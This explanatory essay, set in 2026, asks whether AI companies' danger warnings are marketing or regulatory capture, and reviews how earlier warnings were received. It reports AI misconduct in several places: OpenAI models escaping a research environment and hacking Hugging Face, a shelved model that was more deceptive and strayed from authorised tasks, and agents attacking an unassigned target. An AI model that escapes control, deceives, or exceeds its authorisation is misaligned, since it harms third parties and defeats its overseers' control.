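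A company looking for attention would have handled GPT-2 much as OpenAI did. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that July. But a company that was honestly unsure about the danger would also have released the model in stages, watched for misuse, and published the rest when little appeared. OpenAI had no commercial language model to sell, so withholding GPT-2 cost it hardly any revenue and provides little evidence about its motives. The fear turned out to be exaggerated for that model, which shows poor forecasting rather than bad faith.

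Claude Mythos Preview is a harder case for the critics. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put the model on general sale and instead gave access to selected companies and organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. Self-interest could explain the decision, because exclusivity is good publicity and strengthens ties with large customers. But if the concern was sincere, outsiders should have been able to confirm that the model was unusually dangerous.

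The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in April that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to beat its small, weakly defended practice network. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest network in every completed run. Anthropic had therefore not made up the danger, though it may well have enjoyed the publicity.

A company that advertises its product's danger also gives officials a reason to take the product away, a risk that the marketing charge leaves out. Anthropic reported that in June the US government used an export control directive to suspend access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, the suspension lasted nearly three weeks.

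OpenAI has held back too. In July 2026 its models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks and some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

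OpenAI's decision to hold back the assistant doesn't look like marketing. A boast about power might attract customers, but few businesses want an assistant that deceives them. Still, a purely selfish company would hold back a faulty product, especially two months after its models had hacked another firm, and so would a sincerely worried one. The decision therefore mostly shows that OpenAI thought the fault was real.

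The length of the delay might be more informative. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Either its researchers had fixed the problem or competition had made the company unwilling to wait longer, and outsiders can't tell which without access to the tests.

### Sacks against Anthropic

David Sacks made the best-known accusation of regulatory capture while he was Trump's AI adviser. On 14 October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

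Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

Amodei (2025) replied more fully a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. The law at issue was California's SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. It exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

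The exemption is a good answer to the charge as Sacks made it, because a company that wanted to crush start-ups would be unlikely to ask for them to be exempt. If the law were a case of regulatory capture, we would also expect the other large AI companies to welcome it, since they could afford to comply as easily as Anthropic could. Yet Anthropic was the only major AI company that openly backed it, according to The Decoder, which also mentions reports that OpenAI had used legal threats to pressure the law's supporters.

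Their political spending supports the same conclusion. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen had put tens of millions of dollars into electing AI-friendly candidates and lobbying for light regulation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to a group backing candidates who favour safety rules, while an opposing fund planned to spend $125 million. If strict rules were an easy way for big AI companies to protect their position, more of this money should have gone towards supporting them.

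A subtler version of the charge survives, which is that a company may support rules that burden its rivals more than itself. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 noted that the law would formalise things Anthropic and other leading developers already did. Compliance would therefore cost Anthropic little, while a large rival with laxer practices would have to change. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. But a company that sincerely thought these precautions necessary would also adopt them first and then want everyone else bound by them, so Anthropic's support for SB 53 is consistent with either motive. Amodei was at least aware of how that support might look. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that he praised the law for treating large and small companies differently and said that Anthropic didn't want to "even just be accused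 of stifling competition".

The two men argued again in August 2026. Kahn reports that Baker criticised Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and that Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture. Amodei responded in a post that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down the leading companies, including itself, and favour smaller competitors. He also said that the public's hostility came from a lack of trust, and that the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they hadn't yet delivered the benefits they promised. Sacks then wrote that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He argued that companies would have to wait for approval of their models, and that this would handicap the United States against China.

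Kahn accepts part of the regulatory capture charge, because large companies do find it easier to comply with rules. But he notes that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though restaurants face more regulation than AI companies do under federal law. The comparison shows that regulation needn't destroy competition, but an AI regulator could do more harm to it because a few companies already dominate the field.

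### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 the news site Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. This time, most of the people accusing the company of self-interest were AI safety advocates, who thought the bill was too weak.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The bill would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

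Under Anthropic's draft bill, officials couldn't block a model on their own authority, even if they thought the danger was imminent. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The judge would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

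Hashim compares Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. Both require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's has no licensing or standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects such evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome checks at the lowest price. The draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on some points, including company security and the risks of automating AI research, but Hashim still concludes that business interests won out over safety.

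The bill is poor evidence for Sacks's theory. A company using fear to shut out competitors would likely want expensive licences and a powerful regulator, and this draft has neither. It looks more like ordinary lobbying, in which a company accepts a mild federal law to escape stricter state ones. The safety advocates' accusation against Anthropic is therefore nearly the opposite of Sacks's. Critics could say Anthropic was acting in its own interest whether the bill was strict or weak, so the charge explains little unless they specify the interest.

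Anthropic's leaked private draft doesn't quite match its public position, which suggests the company isn't simply sincere. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that in June the company said Congress shouldn't override state law without a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposed framework. That framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called for "qualified" independent evaluators, but the leaked draft would let evaluators certify themselves.

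Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs, replied that the draft put existing proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and didn't include everything the company wanted. Some ideas, such as those in Amodei's essay on slowing down, were too new, he said. He promised to revise the section on state laws. Zvi Mowshowitz answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so Anthropic must have been willing to accept these terms.

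Bullock, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, suggests a more sympathetic motive: emergency shutdown powers are among the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes. Anthropic had reason to fear this, since the Trump administration had banned it from Pentagon contracts in February and suspended its best models in June. Mowshowitz puts the same point less kindly, saying the company fears rules enforced against itself more than it fears a government too weak to enforce rules on everyone.

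A similar case arose in 2024, when California's legislature considered SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that the bill's sponsor dropped a planned government oversight body after comments from technology companies, including Anthropic, which then gave the bill cautious support. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it. Both times, Anthropic asked for more regulation than most of its rivals did, but less than many safety advocates wanted.

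Of all these cases, the leaked bill is the best evidence of self-interest, because Anthropic wrote it without expecting the public to read it. It suggests that the company asks for less regulation when its own freedom is at stake, but not that it thinks the danger is fictional, since even in private it proposed 72-hour reports on models that might escape control.

### Calling for a slowdown and then selling shares

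In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for companies to slow down. On 19 November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, raising about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called the biggest such offering ever. Plans for an autumn offering were already in the news in August, so he must have known about them when he wrote the essay.

Anthropic's chief executive was preparing a share sale, a time when executives normally avoid asking anyone to limit their company's growth. If governments adopted his plan, Anthropic's models would improve more slowly and its shares might be worth less. People who call the warning marketing argue that the timing was good, because investors would hear that Anthropic's technology was almost too powerful to sell. But the company did not badly need the publicity. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that its annual revenue rate had reached $65 billion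 by August, more than seven times the level at the end of 2025, partly because of demand for its coding tools.

A sincere person might have published the same essay at the same time. Amodei was lead author of a well-known 2016 paper on AI accidents, five years before Anthropic existed, so he didn't take up the subject to sell the company's shares. His emphasis has varied, though. In October 2024 he published a long essay on how well AI could turn out, which according to The Obsolete Newsletter was partly meant to counter his reputation as a "doomer".

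The essay would be stronger evidence of sincerity if Anthropic had given something up for it. Critics can fairly say that its one unconditional promise, access for evaluators, requires little of the company. But Amodei argues that one company slowing down alone would achieve little, so a sincere believer might also refuse to go first. Race warnings from companies are therefore unusually hard to judge, because the argument gives a company a reason not to make the sacrifice that would prove its sincerity.

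### What a motive can tell a listener

If Anyone Builds It gives the standard reply to all these accusations, which is that whether executives can raise money by talking about danger affects how far to trust them, but not how a very capable machine would behave. It accepts that cynicism about technology executives is often justified, but objects to inferring "there is no danger" from "they are liars".

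People with no AI company to promote have given similar warnings. Soares and his colleagues say they told Altman and Musk that founding OpenAI was foolish and likely to increase the danger. In 2023 Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission and a critic of big technology companies, put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 15 percent. Similar warnings have come from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is among the most cited researchers alive and stayed out of the large technology companies. People like these have their own interests, such as book sales, donations or reputation, and many of them rely on the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had reached it separately. But a wish to market AI can't explain why they are worried.

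Employees who resign are a special case because they give up pay and influence to speak. When the researcher Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about human extinction, the news "jolted awake" some lawmakers, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026).

A resignation can reasonably count for more than a company's statement, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is seriously dangerous. She thinks a company would be 80 percent likely to issue a warning if the danger were real, and 60 percent likely if it weren't, because warnings are good publicity.

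In 1,000 situations like this one, the danger would be real in 100, and the company would warn in 80 of those. It would also warn in 540 of the other 900. Of the 620 warnings, 80 would be true, so hearing one should raise her belief that the danger is real from 10 percent to about 13 percent.

Suppose a particular researcher would resign in protest with probability 0.05 if the danger were real and 0.01 if it weren't. In the same 1,000 situations, that gives 5 resignations where the danger is real and 9 where it isn't, so the chance that the danger is real, given a resignation, is 5 in 14, or about 36 percent. The resignation raises her estimate more than the company's warning does because it is five times as likely when the danger is real, while the warning is only a third more likely. In general, she multiplies the odds she started with (here 1 to 9) by how many times as likely the evidence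 is when the danger is real as when it isn't.

The table adds a few variations, again with invented numbers.

| What the listener learns | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it isn't | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company warns | 0.8 | 0.6 | 13% |
| The company warns, but would have done so just as readily without any danger | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10% |
| The company says nothing | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5% |
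| A particular researcher resigns in protest | 0.05 | 0.01 | 36% |
| At least one of 100 such researchers resigns in protest | 0.99 | 0.63 | 15% |

If the motive charge is completely right, and the company would warn just as often if there were no danger, the listener should ignore the warning and keep her estimate of the danger at 10 percent. A critic who shows that Anthropic profits from fear has removed one piece of evidence for the danger but hasn't supplied any against it. The listener should lower her estimate only if companies are *more* likely to warn when the danger is unreal, which is a much stranger claim.

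The last row is a caution about resignations. Among 100 researchers who decide independently, somebody will probably quit in protest even if nothing is wrong, and news coverage will focus on that person. A listener should therefore also consider how many colleagues knew the same things and stayed. Those colleagues may not have been worried, but they may also have hoped to make the work safer from inside, or had shares that were about to become very valuable.

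## How earlier warnings were received, 2015 to 2025

In 2015, critics of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking usually complained that the two men didn't understand AI. Suspicion that people who warn about AI are trying to sell it became common later. From 2015 to 2025, the best-known disputes were about a letter on autonomous weapons, two public statements in 2023, a California bill and a book that predicted AI would kill everyone.

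### The 2015 letter on autonomous weapons

On 28 July 2015, AI and robotics researchers released an open letter on autonomous weapons at a conference in Buenos Aires. Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign to restrict such weapons, published the text and reported 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed.

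The 2015 open letter was about weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, such as armed quadcopters that hunt for people matching a description. The signatories thought these were feasible within years. They asked "whether to start a global AI arms race or to prevent it from starting", and argued that a race was virtually inevitable if one major military power pushed ahead. They reasoned that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no rare materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them, and terrorists and dictators would eventually buy them on the black market. They wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". They did not mention superintelligence or human extinction.

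Some opponents of the letter made ordinary arguments against it. Evan Ackerman of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* thought that nobody could stop these weapons from being built, and that robots might follow the rules of engagement better than soldiers do. If so, he asked, wouldn't armies be obliged to develop them? A Gizmodo writer who had signed the letter replied in *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* that Ackerman had considered only robots that people could still control. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, who helped publish the letter, wrote *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly* in The Conversation in response to a philosopher who had called the letter "misguided" and "reckless". Walsh disagreed with him profoundly but welcomed his arguments.

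Other writers were less polite. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn’t Ban Killer Robots* called Musk a "noted AI doomsayer" and described the letter as a call for a ban on "evil robots".

Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* mocked the 2015 letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, but supported the ban. The writer thought the letter was "more Facebook post than rallying cry" and called Musk's and Hawking's earlier fears of AI "shrill and unsupported", but was embarrassed at having once thought that campaigners were wasting their time. One reason for the change of mind was that almost every major figure in the field had signed, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Both had told the writer that talk of an AI apocalypse was bad for their field, but they still signed a warning about a military AI race.

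The campaign for a ban has had little success since. States discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a UN convention on especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two years developing an "instrument", but gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted such a treaty finished by the end of 2026.

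Ridicule doesn't explain the delay very well, because most governments appear to have accepted the warning. A month earlier, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with two other campaign groups, largely blames a few states for using the convention's consensus rule to block progress. It also points to growing reports that armed forces are already testing and deploying autonomous weapons, so the signatories' forecast of "years, not decades" seems to have been about right.

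### Overpopulation on Mars and the Luddite Award

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the well-known remark about overpopulation on Mars. It was not a reply to the weapons letter, which appeared five months after Robohub reposted the interview in *The case against killer robots* on 27 February 2015.

In Splinter's interview *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from "turning evil" for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said either might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, but he didn't know how to work on it productively now. He was more worried about AI displacing workers.

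A year later Ng told a conference that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars", according to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016). By then campaigners were also using "killer robots" to mean autonomous weapons, which the letter's signatories expected within years. Anyone who heard only that line could easily have thought Ng was dismissing those weapons too.

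Ng was making two claims, that the danger was remote and that nobody could do useful work on it yet. Russell responded in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, that the right time to start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the danger arrives. If astronomers found an asteroid that would hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin. This answers the first claim well but the second less well, because people would at least know what an asteroid was and roughly how to deflect it. Russell thought useful work on AI was possible too, starting with replacing the standard practice of building machines that pursue a fixed objective. Ng's guess that human-level AI might be centuries away now looks much too long.

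In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse. ITIF (2016) accused them of stirring up "fear and hysteria". Its president, Robert Atkinson, said that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite, but that "sci-fi doomsday scenarios" frightened policymakers and the public and would erode support for research. He objected at least as much to the effects of the warnings as to their content. The loss of support he feared is hard to see in what followed, since investors went on to put enormous sums into AI.

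ITIF nominated ten candidates for the award and listed "advocates seeking a ban on 'killer robots'" separately from the eventual winners, so the award was not a response to the weapons letter. The winners got 27 percent of a public vote among candidates the think tank had chosen, so the result does not show what the public thought. *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, in ACM Ubiquity, called the whole award "dumb". Russell thought the charge of Luddism was misdirected, since nobody calls nuclear engineers Luddites for wanting to control a fission reaction.

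### The two statements of 2023

The race was central to the next famous letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023). It described AI labs as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their makers could understand or control. The signatories, who now number 31,810, asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for at least six months. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all the main developers, so that no lab would fall behind by stopping. If the labs couldn't arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

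Many people dismissed the six-month pause as unrealistic, including some who had signed the letter calling for it. *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports interviews with some of the signatories, none of whom was strongly confident that a pause would happen. Few agreed with all or even most of the letter. One said he didn't believe that anybody who signed expected a six-month pause. The interviewees may not have been typical, but critics who ridiculed the letter as naive probably misjudged at least some of its signatories.

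The Statement on AI Risk followed on 30 May. Its signatories agreed, in a single sentence, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who ran the leading AI companies, and Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists. No leader of Meta had signed.

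The sentence does not mention competition, but Dan Hendrycks, who directs the centre, raised it in an email to the Australian broadcaster ABC. According to Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, he compared an AI arms race to a nuclear one and called for global coordination. Executives presumably found the statement easier to sign because it left out the race they were taking part in.

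Critics could no longer say that only outsiders were worried, but some still compared the warnings to films. After Hinton's first public warnings, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". This is a fair criticism of anyone who believes in an AI takeover only because they have seen one on screen, but a resemblance to a film doesn't show that something can't happen. Mittelstadt and Wachter mainly argued that AI was already doing harm and deserved attention now.

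The pause letter cited a paper by the researchers who made this argument most forcefully. Three days after the letter's release, they replied through the DAIR Institute (2023), a research group founded by Timnit Gebru. They thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the letter's sensible recommendations, and that it ignored exploited workers, stolen data, fake media and the concentration of power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper with Gebru, told Reuters that ignoring harms happening now "is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). She also thought that the letter's account of AI benefited supporters of the Future of Life Institute, which published it. This is a version of the motive charge.

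Their reply was harsh but had much in common with the letter. They agreed that "unelected tech leaders" shouldn't decide the future of AI. They described the race towards ever larger systems as a set of decisions "driven by the profit motive", and said regulation must shape those decisions. They accepted that competition was doing harm, but rejected the claim that it might end in powerful machines nobody could control.

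*Nature*'s editorial of June 2023 also dismissed one warning about AI while giving another. In the passage reproduced by the AI Now Institute, a group that studies AI's effects on society, the journal complained that the image of an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating companies. It also complained that a small, homogeneous group of executives and technologists was dominating the debate. But it warned that a real arms race in military AI was already under way and made catastrophic conflict more likely.

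### How many dangers can people attend to?

The distraction objection depends on attention or money being scarce. The fullest version is in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas. They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year and funders can't pay for everything, so making extinction a global priority must leave less for other problems. Remedies for different problems can also conflict. Limiting the release of open models might help prevent a rogue AI, but it might also make AI systems less transparent and help a few companies keep a monopoly.

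Richards and colleagues think extinction is very unlikely, partly because people would have several chances to intervene first. They don't claim it is impossible, and they want some research on it to continue. They compare the case for making it a priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If a possible loss is infinite, it outweighs every other concern at any probability above zero, and they think no sensible person sets priorities that way.

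In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) answered the journal's editorial. Each had run or was running the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, so they had a stake in the subject. They called it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. Their more serious complaint was that the editors hadn't considered the consequences of being wrong. The worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

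Price and Connelly's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals could fail in cold weather. NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price and Connelly suggested commercial aviation as a crude guide. There are about 100,000 flights a day and about three serious accidents a year, so the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. They argued that a technology that might kill everyone should be at least that safe, and that *Nature* couldn't possibly have the expertise to show that AI met such a standard.

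Nobody else could show it either, though, and the same would be true of many new technologies, so a rule that forbids ignoring any catastrophe more likely than 1 in 10 million gives little help in choosing among them. Richards and colleagues have a point here, but their comparison with Pascal's wager only works if the probability is tiny. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance of disaster doesn't need infinite stakes to justify caution, just as a person doesn't need them to refuse to board a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing.

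Both sides use asteroids to make their case. Russell imagines one already on course for Earth, while Richards and colleagues mean asteroids in general, which rarely hit. An emergency project makes sense if an asteroid is on its way, and modest spending makes sense for the general risk. So the two sides disagree mostly about how likely the danger is, and less about how many things people can worry about. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments tested ordinary readers, so they can't settle the question for the budgets and timetables that Richards and colleagues have in mind.

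In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan argued that concerns about AI's current problems and about extinction can support each other, because work on the current problems could also help to prevent extinction. That is probably true of some measures, such as outside audits, but less true of limits on open models.

No pause followed in 2023, but governments did take notice. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the Statement and wrote that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully". That November Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety and set up what is now the AI Security Institute. The warnings helped produce more study of the danger, but they did not lead to any limit on the race.

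### "Doomers" and California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener that would have imposed binding rules on developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. They would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Although the bill wasn't framed as a response to a race, a rule that binds every large developer doing business in the state reduces what any of them can gain by neglecting safety.

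Some opponents called the bill's supporters "doomers" and described the disasters it was meant to prevent as science fiction. LeCun, who had signed the weapons letter nine years earlier and was now Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed the bill on an illusion of existential risk spread by a few think tanks.

The idea behind the word "doomer" was older than its use in this debate, which was fairly new. Vice had written "doomsayer" in 2015, and ITIF preferred "alarmists". According to an essay in Palladium, opponents coined "doomer", and it spread partly because the people it described had no settled name. They first called their cause "AI safety", until people with smaller concerns adopted the phrase, and then the same happened to "AI alignment". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism", which didn't catch on. Some now call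 themselves doomers for lack of a better name. The label is convenient for critics because it covers both people who are sure of catastrophe and people who think there is a 10 percent chance of it, and the first group is easier to mock.

Companies and academics also objected to SB 1047 without mocking it. They argued that the developer of an open model can't control what strangers do with it, and that the law should regulate harmful uses rather than the technology. OpenAI warned that the bill would drive talent out of California and said the federal government should set such rules. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill too, so the dispute didn't strictly follow party lines. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, as did Musk, who owns an AI company.

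Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, so it might miss smaller dangerous ones and give the public a false sense of security. Heavy industry lobbying may have mattered more than his stated reasons. Still, if ridicule had persuaded him that the danger wasn't real, he would hardly have signed SB 53, a milder law aimed at the same kind of danger, a year later.

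### The reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if any company or country builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone will die. On this view, it doesn't matter who wins the race, because a rival's superintelligence would be no deadlier than one's own. They want an international treaty against building superintelligence, enforced with military strikes on data centres if all else fails.

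The book became a bestseller and was praised by people outside the field, including Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Reviews were mixed. *The Guardian* took the argument seriously, while *New Scientist* said AI wasn't going to kill us all. In *The Atlantic*, the science writer Adam Becker called people like Yudkowsky and Soares "useful idiots", meaning that their talk of godlike machines serves the companies they oppose. Accusations about motive usually imply insincerity, but Becker's accepts that they believe what they say.

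Some critics shared the authors' worry. The philosopher William MacAskill, who has long argued for taking existential risks seriously, thought the book far too confident. A critic like him could reject the claim that doom is nearly certain and still want governments to slow the race. A count of favourable and unfavourable reviews would group MacAskill with Becker.

No government has adopted the treaty. But the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, released the same autumn, has attracted 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. The signatures show that years of being called doomers hadn't made it harder for campaigners to find supporters. They don't show that public opinion had shifted,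 because signatories are self-selected.

### Did the warnings start the race?

The 2025 Palladium essay argues that the warners inspired the founders of OpenAI and other leading labs to build superintelligence by persuading people that it was possible and supremely powerful. This criticism would be awkward for the warners even if they are right about the danger. The essay predicts that they will repeat the mistake with governments. If they convince Washington that AI is the key to the future, it says, the government won't halt development but will drive it forward for military purposes, as it has done with other powerful technologies.

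Altman warned about superhuman AI in 2015 and helped found OpenAI in December of that year. OpenAI and Anthropic exist partly because their founders took the danger seriously and concluded that they should build the technology themselves.

But several large companies were investing heavily in AI by then. Google had bought DeepMind, and LeCun and Ng were running research at Facebook and Baidu while arguing that fears of evil machines were misplaced. Commercial competition would probably have produced some kind of race even without the warnings. The warnings may well have started it sooner or changed who led it. Soares says some of the warners at least tried to talk Altman and Musk out of it.

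The prediction about governments is harder to judge. A congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, but fear of China and the visible progress of AI could explain that without warnings of extinction. *Nature*'s editors made nearly the same charge in 2023, although they wanted more regulation and the Palladium essay opposes it. The closest experimental evidence, from GovAI, counts against the prediction, since Musk's warning made Americans less keen on military AI. Officials may react differently from survey respondents because they would be held responsible for losing a race.

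Even if the whole charge is correct, it means that the warnings backfired, not that they were false. The warners also had no obvious alternative, since staying silent would have worked only if nobody else noticed what AI might become.

### Whether ridicule was typical

Memorable insults are poor evidence of how most people responded, so studies of news coverage are helpful. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) used software to detect language about danger in articles from before and after ChatGPT's release. The share of language about warnings grew much larger, a shift "towards caution and perhaps even alarmism". References to unspecified "AI risks" also became more common. This isn't the change one would expect if newspapers had mostly treated the warnings as a joke, although a mocking article about a warning would also contain such language.

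Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, a commentary hostile to the warnings, complains that the press was "flooded with doomsday scenarios" in 2023. One of its examples is a June 2023 *TIME* cover that read "The End of Humanity". Because the commentary blames journalists for taking the warnings seriously, it may exaggerate how seriously they took them.

*Disappointment or hype* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed three leading American dailies and found a cautious tone, with more emphasis on everyday uses and current effects than on speculative futures. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from 2020 to 2023, which found a recurring assumption that AI's advance was inevitable, even if nobody knew where it would lead. That assumption may weaken warnings about an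 AI race more than mockery does, because readers who think AI can't be stopped have little reason to ask whether anyone should try.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) also found that coverage of nearly every category of AI risk varied by country, so the American press isn't representative of the press in other countries. None of these studies was designed to count ridicule, and all of them looked at news outlets, so they would miss jokes on social media. They make it unlikely that newspapers mainly ridiculed the warnings after 2022, but they can't show how common ridicule was outside the news media.

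### How the grounds for dismissal changed

Objections that events could test weakened the most. In 2015 a critic could say that Musk and Hawking were amateurs and that human-level AI might be centuries away. After Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the main AI companies signed the 2023 statement, critics could no longer dismiss the warnings as the work of amateurs, and each new generation of models made the long timeline harder to defend. Critics came to rely more on claims about priorities, motives and the cost of regulation, which remain arguable however capable AI becomes. They compared the warnings to science fiction throughout the period, perhaps because the comparison doesn't require a forecast.

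Researchers' views didn't all move in the same direction. In 2015 Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio both signed the open letter on autonomous weapons and thought talk of an apocalypse was harmful. By 2024 Bengio supported California's SB 1047 because he was concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, while LeCun still called those risks an illusion.

These four episodes are well known because each caused a public quarrel, often involving a celebrity or a memorable insult. A warning that officials quietly accepted, or that nobody noticed, would be much less likely to appear in a history like this one. The four cases therefore show what kinds of dismissal occurred and how people answered them, but not how often warnings about an AI race were dismissed.

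## The warnings of September 2026 and the reply that they were a hoax

In the summer of 2026, a group of AI agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack. A researcher's resignation and a chief executive's essay followed in September. Together they brought the warning about an AI arms race to a much larger audience than the letters of 2015 and 2023 had reached, and President Trump replied that the warning was a hoax.

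### The attack on Hugging Face

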